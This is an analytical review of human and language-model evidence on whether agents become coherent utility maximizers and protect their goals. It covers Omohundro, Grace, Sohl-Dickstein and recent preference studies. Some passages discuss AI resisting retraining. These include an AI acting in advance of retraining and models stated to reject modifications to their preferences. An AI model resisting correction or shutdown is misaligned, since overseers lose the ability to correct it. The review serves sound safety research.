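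Smallenbroek and colleagues found a similar pattern in two German studies lasting 18 and 26 years, one of peace activists and one of the general population. All the values they measured changed up to about the age of 40, though more slowly than studies of younger people had found. As people grew older, they cared more about helping others and about security and tradition, and less about success and power. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* points out that long studies like these are still rare.

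If people were determined to guard their values and good at it, their values would hardly change in adulthood. The panels show that they do change, so people either aren't determined to guard them or aren't good at it, but the panels don't show which. A person whose values drift over 12 years may never have noticed the change, let alone agreed to it. Values are more stable later in life, but that could be because older people defend their values or because they have fewer new experiences.

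### A stable value behind the changes?

A defender of goal preservation can say that people who welcome change are serving a deeper value that stays the same, such as wanting to be right about what matters. Bostrom suggests that people often let their values drift because they don't know exactly what those values are. Someone who stops eating meat after a philosophy class might say that they always cared about suffering and only now see what that implies. On this view, they have changed a belief about their values but not the values themselves.

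This also explains why the class is acceptable and Gandhi's pill is not. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* describes the common intuitions that people can be mistaken about what is right and can learn better, but that changing what someone thinks is right with a pill doesn't change what is right. Gandhi has no reason to think the pill would correct a mistake.

The choice to become a parent needs a different explanation, because having a child doesn't usually correct a mistaken belief about what matters. Bostrom suggests that prospective parents may already value becoming someone who cares about another person for that person's sake, or may want experiences that only parents have. Paul suggests that people make such choices to discover a new life, which can also be read as acting on a value they already have, curiosity.

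Callard denies that this works for aspiration. *Proleptic Reasons*, her earlier paper, argues that learning a new way of valuing something can't be analysed as satisfying values one already has. If the music student only wanted to be a cultured person, she might be satisfied once she could talk convincingly about Beethoven. But she wants to hear what is good in the music, which she can't yet describe. A defender could answer that she already wants to love whatever in music deserves it. They would then disagree about whether such an open-ended wish counts as a value she already has.

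This defence can make the claim about goal preservation impossible to test. If people who refuse a change are guarding their values, and people who accept one are serving a higher value, then no behaviour could count against the claim. The remedy, as when regret is counted as part of an outcome, is to describe the higher value in advance.

If people want their values to be right, we would expect them to look for the best arguments against those values. We would also expect them to accept a change that comes from an argument but refuse a pill that would have the same effect, and to give up a new value if they learn that it rests on false information. In one survey experiment, people were more troubled by a programme that used a pill to increase children's empathy than by one that used a video game. This fits the prediction about pills only loosely, because a video game isn't an argument and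 people may have been worried about side effects.

Even if the predictions hold, wanting to be right does not fix a person's other values. Someone whose only fixed value is getting things right could start as a socialist landowner and become a conservative one if the arguments seemed good enough. Omohundro's agent protects the specific things it wants, so this defence preserves only a much weaker version of the claim.

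### Reasons, manipulation and what is at stake

A person's later approval of a change in their values doesn't show that the change was legitimate, since Gandhi would approve of the pill after taking it. Pettigrew discusses the same problem with nudges, which steer people towards a choice without forcing them. L. A. Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein pointed out that if a nudge leads to an experience that changes someone's values, the person may approve of the nudge only because their values have changed.

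In *Autonomy for Changing Selves* (2021), Pettigrew notes that values can change because of outside forces, from within or for no particular reason. It is more useful to ask whether the person would still accept the influence if they understood how it worked, and whether new evidence could still change their mind afterwards, than to ask where the change came from. A good argument usually comes from someone else, and an obsession can come from within. A university course can pass both tests, while a cult that cuts recruits off from their friends probably fails both. Becoming a parent passes the first but perhaps not the second, since most parents would go on loving their child whatever they learned.

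The formula above implies that people should guard a value only as strongly as the later choices it affects matter by their present standards, which is the size of u(a) − u(b). If someone's favourite band changes, they will go to different concerts, which is a very small loss by their present standards, so people who let their tastes drift are no evidence against goal preservation. Parenthood and religious conversion are much better evidence, because they can change what someone does with most of their time and money. A new parent may spend on their child what they would once have given to charity, and a convert may come to think that their old ambitions were worthless.

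However, people who underestimate how much they will change may have a child without realizing that they are giving up something they now value. Researchers could test whether prospective parents welcome the change or fail to foresee it by asking which of their priorities they expect to lose, then checking whether those who predict the most change are less likely to have a child.

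## What does the human evidence imply for arguments about advanced AI?

The human evidence gives a modest reason to doubt that advanced AI systems will turn themselves into expected utility maximizers by reflecting on their choices. It bears much less on whether developers will train AI systems to be coherent, and hardly at all on how much harm an inconsistent but very capable system could do.

### The premises one at a time

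The first six rows of this table follow Omohundro's steps, and the last is Yudkowsky's claim.

| Premise | What people do | Effect on the premise |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligent systems act to achieve their goals | They have goals, but carry out only about half of their intentions | Little |
| A system that can change itself will first study itself and clarify its goals | They try to become calmer or more diligent, and rarely look for contradictions in their preferences | Weakens it |
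| Incoherence wastes resources | They lose money on dominated health plans, but someone with gaps in their preferences can avoid sure losses | Supports it for some axioms only |
| A system that inspects itself removes every weakness worth removing | They fix the inconsistency a trader exploits, and only partly fix others | Weakens it |
| The end point is an expected utility maximizer | On reflection they favour transitivity and dominance, but disagree about independence | Weakens it |
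| The agent protects its utility function | They refuse some changes to their values and choose others | Weakens it as a general rule |
| Very capable agents avoid dominated strategies that others can spot | Better reasoners make somewhat fewer such errors | Supports it slightly |

Doubts about whether reflection leads to coherent utility maximization are the hardest to attribute to human weakness. In the Osnabrück experiment, participants could follow the sure-thing principle just by picking a different gamble, which took no willpower or access to their own brains, yet about as many abandoned the principle as adopted it. People's lack of interest in finding contradictions is weaker evidence, because they might look harder if they thought they could fix them.

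### Would coherence change what an AI system does?

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2018 that coherence alone implies nothing about behaviour. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, sets out the objection with a creature that only twitches. Let h be the whole history of the world so far and a an action, and define

U(h, a) = 1 if the creature would do a after h, and 0 otherwise.

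Any system maximizes expected utility if its utility function gives the highest possible score to whatever it does. A money pump can't prove otherwise. Someone who pays an airline to fly them to Paris and back ends up where they started with less money, but they may simply have wanted the trip. So we can't infer whether an AI system will gather resources or resist being switched off just from knowing that it maximizes some utility function. Describing the outcomes in advance blocks this construction, but someone then has to specify which outcomes the system cares about, because the expected utility axioms don't.

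Grace replies that coherence can make some behaviour more likely without ruling any out, and that whether an agent is coherent depends on what it wants as well as what it does. Suppose an AI assistant buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It switches to a $7 membership that includes morning classes, then accepts $1 off for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week and gets no more than the $5 membership offered. An observer could invent a utility function that fits these purchases. But if the assistant wants its user to have both a good membership and more money, and is merely weighing the two inconsistently, it has a reason to change.

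Grace expects an agent that becomes more coherent to want roughly what it wanted before, but to waste less. An agent that values a red ball at anywhere from ten to fifteen blue ones will probably settle on about twelve, and is unlikely to start caring about exact sequences of twitches. More coherent agents would therefore usually pursue ordinary goals more effectively.

In the comments on the post, Grace and Shah agreed on most of this. Both find it plausible that an agent with some drive toward particular outcomes has a reason to pursue them more consistently, and neither knows how strong that reason is in practice. Shah doubts an earlier step, that being intelligent leads to having goals at all. Human evidence can't settle that doubt, but it is a good test of the step they both accept, because people clearly have goals. The pressure toward consistency seems real in people but uneven. Grace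 draws a similar lesson from the Allais problem, noting that hundreds of thousands of years have not made humans coherent.

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, objects in the same discussion that nobody has explained what it would mean for a real agent's inner workings to maximize expected utility. He compares utility to the "health points" of computer game characters, who die when the points reach zero. Daniel Kokotajlo answers that such a score would be very useful to a doctor deciding whom to treat first. Ngo grants this, but says it would be a poor guide to designing an artificial liver. Some of the human evidence supports Ngo, since the Cornell students who said answering the questions had changed what they wanted may have had no definite preference beforehand.

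Grace also doubts that a truly incoherent agent should, by its own standards, want to reform. Suppose someone is equally happy with an apple or $1, and equally happy with an apple or $2. They will trade $2 for an apple and then the apple for $1. An observer would say they lost a dollar, but they were content with each trade and could conclude that $1 and $2 are worth the same. Nothing in their preferences determines which one should change.

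People usually revise their preferences in the expected direction. Those who lost money through preference reversals changed the prices they put on bets rather than deciding that the money was worthless, probably because they were surer about the money than about the value of a bet. But in the Allais problem, people can be equally sure of their liking for a guarantee and of Savage's argument against it. Reflection may therefore make an agent more coherent when some of its preferences are much firmer than others, but otherwise change them in no predictable direction.

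### The case against strong coherence

*Contra “Strong Coherence”* (2023), by the pseudonymous writer DragonGod, argues that having a fixed goal is unnatural for an intelligent agent. A strongly coherent agent always picks the action with the highest expected value according to one unchanging utility function over states of the world. No known animal works like this. Evolution selected mammals for reproductive success, but they ended up valuing play, friendship and love for their own sake. On this view, values are context-dependent influences on decisions, and success strengthens them. Deep learning also strengthens whatever has worked, so it might produce values of the same kind.

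DragonGod argues that an agent with many values would not choose to become a simple maximizer, and asks a critic whether he would take a pill that turned him into one. Most people would presumably refuse, for the same reason that Gandhi, in a thought experiment, refuses a pill that would make him want to murder people. So if agents protect their current values, as Omohundro expects, an agent with many values has a strong reason not to trade them for a single goal.

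The argument works better against a single simple goal than against coherence. A utility function can include love, play and friendship, and someone can trade them off consistently without giving any of them up. DragonGod accepts that people avoid plainly wasteful choices, and one commenter expects agents to resolve the conflicts they notice without becoming utility maximizers in every context. The human evidence fits that prediction well, since people resolve particular contradictions but seldom try to rebuild all their preferences around a formula.

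Another commenter replies that agents with messy values can still build a coherent optimizer, as humans may be doing now. DragonGod answers that nobody knows how to design a sophisticated mind directly, and that the search methods developers rely on don't produce utility maximizers. This answer is the weakest part of the case. Developers could wrap a messy but capable system in a program that scores its plans against a fixed goal, so evidence that humans don't become maximizers can't rule out that they will build one.

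### Do smarter things seem more coherent?

Sohl-Dickstein (2023), a machine learning researcher, suspects that agents generally become less coherent as they become more intelligent. He tested the idea on 14 acquaintances with research experience in neuroscience or machine learning. Four of them together listed 60 machine learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and human institutions. Five people, one of whom had also written a list, then ranked every entry by intelligence. Six others ranked every entry by coherence. He told them to judge this by how well a single fixed utility function accounts for the entity's behaviour and how far the entity avoids undermining itself. He didn't tell them his hypothesis.

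Within each of three groups (living creatures, institutions and machine learning models), the raters judged the more intelligent entries less coherent. They also judged the models far less coherent than living creatures of similar intelligence. But the six coherence rankings differed widely, so the raters may have understood the question differently. The intelligence rankings also contain oddities. A commenter on *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, Sohl-Dickstein's post about the survey, points out that only two of the five raters put the language model GPT-3 above an oak tree. The same commenter found little sign of the trend among people alone, the comparison that matters most here. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) have since measured AI models instead of relying on such impressions.

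Even if the raters were right about behaviour, clever agents may look incoherent only because they attempt more. An amoeba can do so little that it has few chances to work against itself, whereas a person can run the heater with a window open. A comment on *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* distinguishes relative coherence, which is how well an agent's activities fit together compared with how well they could, from absolute coherence, which is how much the agent can coordinate at all. A company with thousands of employees may waste more opportunities than it did with ten, but still carry out projects that ten people couldn't.

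The budget experiments avoid this problem by giving everyone the same choices. In the Dutch survey, people who scored higher on the Cognitive Reflection Test were slightly more consistent, the opposite of the trend in the rankings. Another commenter suggests that the institutions in the rankings may also be a biased sample. An institution that is neither intelligent nor coherent is unlikely to become well known, so the less intelligent of the well-known institutions will tend to be more coherent, even if the two qualities are unrelated in general.

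Sohl-Dickstein concludes that people should worry less about a superintelligent AI pursuing the wrong goal. But he allows that an agent's effectiveness may be roughly its capability multiplied by the share of it that the agent uses coherently. An agent with 10 units of capability and 90% coherence would apply 9 units to its goals, while one with 100 units and 50% coherence would apply 50. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* argues, for example, that the US Congress, which the raters considered one of the least coherent institutions, would be formidable if it could achieve almost anything it wanted.

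### How humans may mislead

Grace describes three ways agents might become coherent. They might reform themselves, their makers or a selection process might make them coherent, or coherent agents might outcompete the rest. Most of the human evidence concerns self-reform, and even there, several differences between people and AI systems limit what it shows about AI.

People can change how their minds work only indirectly, such as by meditating in the hope of becoming calmer, whereas an AI system with access to its own code could edit itself directly. One commenter on Sohl-Dickstein's post argues that an engineered mind should be easier to reform than an evolved one, even if it is also a mess. But a system that can rewrite a neural network's weights may not be able to identify which ones to change. Better tools also help only an agent that wants to use them, and many people keep violating the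 independence axiom even when complying would take no effort.

People also have little time. Checking every pair of 3,000 beliefs for contradictions would take a person months, but a program that checks a million pairs a second would finish in under five seconds. More complex contradictions take much longer to find. The same program would need 75 minutes to check every set of three beliefs and 39 days to check every set of four. *Math for AI safety* (2026) also describes the assumption of unlimited computation as a serious drawback of the theory, since exact maximization means comparing an exponentially large number of possible futures. So faster agents should catch more contradictions, but not all of them.

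Evolution selected for reproduction rather than consistency, and may even have favoured some apparent incoherence, since hypocrisy can benefit a social animal. Developers, by contrast, often train AI agents by reinforcement learning, which scores their actions with an explicit numerical reward. This makes the agents more likely to act coherently with respect to that reward during training. Sohl-Dickstein replies that people then use the models on tasks where the original objective no longer applies. He adds that reinforcement learning usually lacks a fixed objective even during training, partly because systems learn from out-of-date data.

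The penalties people face for incoherence are weak and easy to miss, whereas developers can penalize an AI system every time it undermines its own work. Companies have a strong commercial reason to do so, because a system that keeps reversing its decisions can't finish a long task. This difference in penalties matters most, since people also correct themselves quickly when the penalty is immediate and repeated. But they mostly correct the inconsistency that cost them money. If AI systems learn the same way, training would remove the contradictions that interfere with their work and leave many others.

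Developers can also copy an AI system, test thousands of variants and keep the most consistent. Nobody can do this with people, and the way a profession selects traders is only loosely similar. The Chicago traders' mixed results suggest that selecting for success in one job needn't produce general coherence. Developers might get closer to it by testing directly for consistency across many kinds of problem.

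The main difference between humans and AI systems in goal preservation is foresight. People often don't see changes in their values coming, but an AI system that knew its developers were about to retrain it would be more like Parfit's nobleman, and could act in advance. Unforeseen changes in human values are therefore poor evidence about how such a system would behave. People who choose parenthood knowing that it will change their priorities are better evidence, but even they don't face someone else who wants to replace their values.

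### Where the analogy may hold

Language models learn from human writing, so they may pick up human patterns of choice. *Incoherent Values? (2026)* found current models less coherent than earlier work had suggested, but that alone doesn't show that the models inherited their inconsistencies from people. Human writing includes both Savage's argument and Allais's, and a model could learn to follow either.

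Other parts of the analogy don't depend on how a mind came about. Whether past risks should affect present choices is the same question for a machine as for a person, and a machine could use the same alternatives to adopting all four axioms, such as Thornley's policy for incomplete preferences. Omohundro's argument is about intelligent systems of any design. If its defenders exclude humans as too limited, they need to say what level of ability the argument requires.

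### How far to change one's mind

A rough calculation shows how much depends on these differences. Take the claim that capable, reflective agents reshape themselves into expected utility maximizers. Suppose the mixed human record had a 90% chance of occurring if the claim is false, and also if it is true but human limitations hide the tendency. If the claim is true and nothing hides it, suppose the chance was only 10%. Bayes' rule then gives these results:

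| Confidence in the claim beforehand | Afterwards, if limitations had a 50% chance of hiding it | Afterwards, if they had an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 83% | 88% |
| 70% | 56% | 66% |

The inputs are judgments rather than measurements. People's failures at self-control support the 80% column, because a machine might not share them. The revision experiments support the 50% column, because participants could change their choices at will. A reader who started at 70% should probably lower that to about 60%.

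The human evidence should make us slightly more confident that advanced AI will avoid obviously dominated strategies, since people tend to avoid such strategies when they can see that they are dominated. It should make us a little less confident that AI will protect all its current values, but this drop should be smaller than the drop in our confidence in self-reform, because people often fail to foresee how they will change. Anyone who expects coherence to come mainly from training should barely change their view, since almost none of the human evidence involves agents whose makers could penalize every costly inconsistency.

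## Do AI models become more coherent as they become more capable?

More capable language models usually choose more consistently between simple outcomes, but the trend weakens or disappears in stricter tests. Letting a model reason before it answers often improves consistency more than making it larger. There is less evidence that models' preferences guide what they do. No study has tested whether models that modify themselves become more coherent.

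Researchers have measured whether a model's stated preferences fit together, whether those preferences guide its actions, and whether it performs a task the same way each time. A model can have the first property without the second, and neither guarantees the third.

### Fitting utilities to a model's choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) made 23 language models choose between two outcomes from a list of 500, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property", by answering A or B. They asked each question 20 times and swapped the order of the options for half of those, because some models favour whichever option comes first.

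They then fitted a utility to each outcome. To allow for varying answers, they treated each utility as a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The probability that the model chooses x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If x has a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 0.6, and y has 0.2 and 0.8, the formula gives Φ(1), or about 84%.

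To test the fit, Mazeika and colleagues held back some of the choices. GPT-4o's fitted utilities predicted 92.0% of these, compared with 50.3% for a program that answered at random. Accuracy rose with models' scores on a general-knowledge test (correlation 0.76). The researchers also looked for circular preferences among sets of three outcomes. Random answers would be circular 25% of the time, because two of the eight possible patterns are circular. The largest models' answers were circular less than 1% of the time.

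More capable models also came closer to maximizing expected utility. The researchers compared the utility of a gamble, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, with the average utility of its outcomes. The gap shrank as test scores rose, with a correlation of −0.87. On delayed rewards, however, larger models came closer to hyperbolic discounting, which leads people to reverse their preferences.

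The correlation of 0.76 looks much stronger than the 0.19 between reasoning and consistency among Dutch adults, but the models probably covered a far wider range of ability, which tends to strengthen correlations. The study also provides little evidence about completeness. Larger models answered more decisively, but every model had to pick an option, so none could express a gap in its preferences.

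### Does the trend hold in other tests?

The models' choices in that study had no consequences, but in *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026), 20 models had to carry out the tasks they chose. In one experiment, a model chose which of two questions to answer, most of them from the website Quora. In another, it chose one of two professional tasks from a collection called GDPval and started work on it. On the Quora questions, more capable models tended to have fewer circular preferences (r = −0.67).

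Position bias explains some of this trend. If a model always takes the first option and the researchers shuffle the options, its choices will look random. Without the most biased models, the correlation was −0.60 across 14 models on the Quora questions. On GDPval it was only −0.25 across 13 models, which could easily be chance. Wang and colleagues prefer the full results, because a preference that depends on position is incoherent whatever the cause. That is reasonable, but part of the improvement then resembles a person learning to ignore the wording of a question, rather than a person resolving a conflict among their values.

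On simple financial choices, models have little room to become more coherent. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) asked twelve models to choose between investments with stated average returns and risks. Their choices were almost perfectly transitive, and they rejected investments that were worse on both measures. But how strongly a model favoured an option could change if the option was moved to another position, or if a third option was added that was clearly worse than one of the others. These effects rarely changed the choice unless the model was nearly indifferent. The students in the budget experiments violated dominance far more often, but they had to work out the odds and payoffs for themselves.

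*Incoherent Values?* reports a harder test. A model that would rather save 100 people than open a national park shouldn't choose the park if it could save 200. The researchers wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from worst to best, and compared every version with 30 other outcomes. For each of those other outcomes, a model passed if it never chose a better version less often than a worse one. On average, models passed 59.5% of the time, although they put two versions of the same outcome in the right order 97.3% of the time.

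| Model | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Reasoning helped five of these six models, and the smallest GPT-5.4 model with reasoning did better than the largest without it. Size made no consistent difference. With reasoning, models passed 89% of the time on outcomes about life and species, but only 39% on outcomes about personal freedom. *Incoherent Values?* suggests models may reproduce the disagreements in the text they learned from.

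The test is strict in that a single small dip counts as a failure, even though the models' choices mostly moved in the right direction. But it is also too lenient, because a model that ignored the improvements completely would pass. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, but its choices changed unusually little between the worst version and the best.

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) also found in *Sparks of Rationality* that models satisfied the axioms, including transitivity and independence, more often when they reasoned first. By comparison, asking philosophers to reflect did not reduce the effects of order and wording on their judgments, though the tasks were very different. One small reasoning model still strongly preferred known odds to unknown ones, a preference that Ellsberg thought reasonable people might keep. That choice alone doesn't violate the axioms, because the model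 might have expected the unknown odds to be worse.

### One ranking, several or none?

Researchers who fit a utility function to a model's choices treat contradictions as noise around a single ranking. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested this assumption on seven models. If a model usually chooses A over B and B over C, and the noise is similar for every item, it should choose A over C at least as reliably as it makes either of the other choices. In nearly every case, the models broke this rule more than chance would explain. In dilemmas about whom a runaway car should hit, one model chose an athlete over an executive and the executive over an old woman, but the old woman over the athlete.

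The formula Mazeika and colleagues use lets some outcomes be noisier than others, so it could produce some of these violations, but not a full circle like that one.

Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model may have several consistent rankings and switch between them. Suppose it uses the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB equally often. It will then choose A over B, B over C, and C over A two-thirds of the time each, so its overall preferences are circular although none of the rankings is. Majority votes can be circular for the same reason.

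A statistical model with several rankings often predicted choices better than a model with one. In the car dilemmas, it needed the equivalent of about 4.9 rankings for one language model, 1.0 for another, and 2.6 for human answers. But the human answers came from many people, each of whom may have had only one ranking. Conflicting values are also only part of the explanation for the contradictions, because similar ones appeared when language models compared city populations, where there is a right answer.

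*Do large language models rank moral values?* (November 2026) gives less support to the idea of several rankings. Wasson, Song and colleagues asked five models which of two moral violations was worse, such as a betrayal of loyalty or an act of cruelty. The models answered without reasoning first.

| Standard | Sets of choices that met it (of 60) |
|---|---|
| The more common choice in every pair fits one ranking | 36 |
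| At least 90% of the choices in every pair fit one ranking | 8 |
| The choices fit a mixture of consistent rankings | 13 |

The 36 sets are evidence of coherence, because the seven moral principles form 21 pairs and random choices would fit a single ranking only about once in 416 sets. But reversing the order of the options changed the ranking, or whether there was one, in 26 of 30 cases.

Averaging each model's choices over all its sets concealed this. Four of the five models then seemed to have a single ranking, and those four rankings were almost identical. For three of the four, the average ranking matched none of the rankings from that model's separate sets. Mazeika and colleagues also average over the order of the options, so their method may make models look steadier than they are in any one conversation.

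### Do stated preferences guide what models do?

If fitted utilities describe goals, a model should work harder for outcomes it ranks highly. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities for seven models, and these utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. If a model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome the model had ranked high or low. Other models judged the work without knowing the prize.

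| What the researchers compared | How often judges preferred the work from the first condition |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome or low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal for effort or no appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome or no stated outcome | 40.5% |

The 95% confidence interval for the high-ranked outcomes runs from 48.7% to 53.6%, so any effect was small. The models were able to write better, since they did so when the researchers urged them to try hard. They did respond to some prizes, writing worse when success would fund something harmful.

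This doesn't violate any axiom, because a model could consistently give more weight to following its instructions than to who gets the money. But it means a fitted utility function can predict a model's answers to survey questions and still be a poor guide to the model's goals.

Other kinds of behaviour match fitted utilities more closely. Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire, and found that larger models more often named the option with the highest fitted utility. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, models also had to do the tasks they chose. So preferences may carry over from one choice to another without affecting effort.

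People often fail to act on their intentions too, but strengthening a person's intention changes their behaviour at least modestly. Offering these models an outcome they ranked highly had no clear effect on their behaviour. The comparison is loose, because the models had only stated a preference about the outcome, not formed an intention to achieve it.

### Are models' mistakes systematic or random?

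Coherent preferences also don't guarantee reliable performance. Hägele and colleagues measured whether models fail in the same way each time or in different ways. They split the average error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much the answers differ from one another. The share of the error that comes from variance is what they call error-incoherence. Suppose the right answer to a question is 10:

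| Model's answers | Bias² | Variance | Error | Share from variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 13 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0% |
| 7 or 13, equally often | 0 | 9 | 9 | 100% |
| 10 or 14, equally often | 4 | 4 | 8 | 50% |

For multiple-choice questions, the researchers used a similar formula based on probabilities. They tested models on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each.

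Error-incoherence was higher on questions that took more reasoning or more actions. This could be because such questions are harder, so the researchers also compared shorter and longer attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were again more incoherent, though about equally accurate. Within the Qwen3 family, larger models had lower error-incoherence on easy questions. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence tended to rise with model size, though the trend was noisy.

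In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the models got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance, so they apparently learned the goal sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI may fail more like an industrial accident than like an agent pursuing the wrong goal. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects to measuring incoherence as the share of error that comes from variance. By that measure, a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as almost completely incoherent even though it hardly ever goes wrong, while a broken model that always gives the same answer would count as perfectly coherent. Sohl-Dickstein, a coauthor of Hägele's, replies that having the nearly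 perfect model would be a much better situation, and that measured trends should predict future systems better than thought experiments do.

The reply works if the bias is measured against what people actually want. But Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks had well-specified goals. They expect that if developers trained a model towards the wrong goal, the resulting bias would dominate as the model became more capable. The study therefore gives little reassurance about that danger.

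*Another short critique of the Anthropic “Hot Mess” paper* argues that the experiments don't settle the conclusion. A model that struggles with a question may both think for longer and guess differently each time, so the long reasoning may not be causing the incoherence. When the researchers instead gave models a larger reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly for all but one model. This fits the evidence that reasoning makes stated preferences more consistent.

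Averaging several attempts also reduced the variance. In the last row of the table above, averaging four independent answers would cut the variance from 4 to 1 and leave the bias unchanged, so variance would account for only 20% of the error. But an agent acting in the world often can't undo an action and try again. The models in these experiments, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, are well behind the current frontier, so the results for larger models are only a rough guide to today's systems.

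People's answers also vary from one occasion to the next, as the Cornell students' investment choices did. But those choices had no right answer, so the students' inconsistency cannot be divided into bias and variance.

### Can models become more coherent through training or self-modification?

Developers can train models to be more coherent. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) trained models to keep their stated beliefs and choose the action with the highest expected utility. The models became substantially more coherent, and in many cases the improvement carried over to subjects and wordings not covered in training. People trained in cost-benefit rules also applied them to new problems. Buchanan and Foster used similar training to give a model a chosen attitude to risk.

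None of this tests Omohundro's prediction that a system will make itself coherent. Researchers have begun to study self-modification, but they have measured things other than coherence. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six models repeatedly rewrite the standing instructions that shape their behaviour. In some runs the models had no assigned goal, and in others they were told to make themselves happier or better.

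Two Claude models chose to stop revising their instructions in every run, but GPT-4o did so in only 11%. Stroganov extended one GPT-4o run, which reached 101 rounds of changes. Honesty, clarity and curiosity appeared in all six models' instructions and lasted through many revisions. However, Stroganov measured the content of the instructions, not whether the models' choices became more consistent. Rewriting instructions is also closer to adopting a personal rule than to editing one's own brain, because the underlying model stays the same.

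*Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen, 2026) studied coding agents that improved their own programs over many sessions after being given short statements of values, such as a preference for bold changes over safe ones. When the agents could also revise these values, the performance gap between groups narrowed, as the best groups got worse and the worst got better. The agents may have moved towards similar values, but a change in performance can't show whether their preferences became more coherent.

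There is some evidence that bears on whether models try to preserve their goals, but it comes from what they say they would choose. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models were less willing to accept big changes to their future preferences. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) reports that training models on descriptions of themselves led some of them to reject modifications more often, even when the descriptions contained no goals. People resist some changes to their values and welcome others. Neither study gave models a real chance to prevent a change to themselves.
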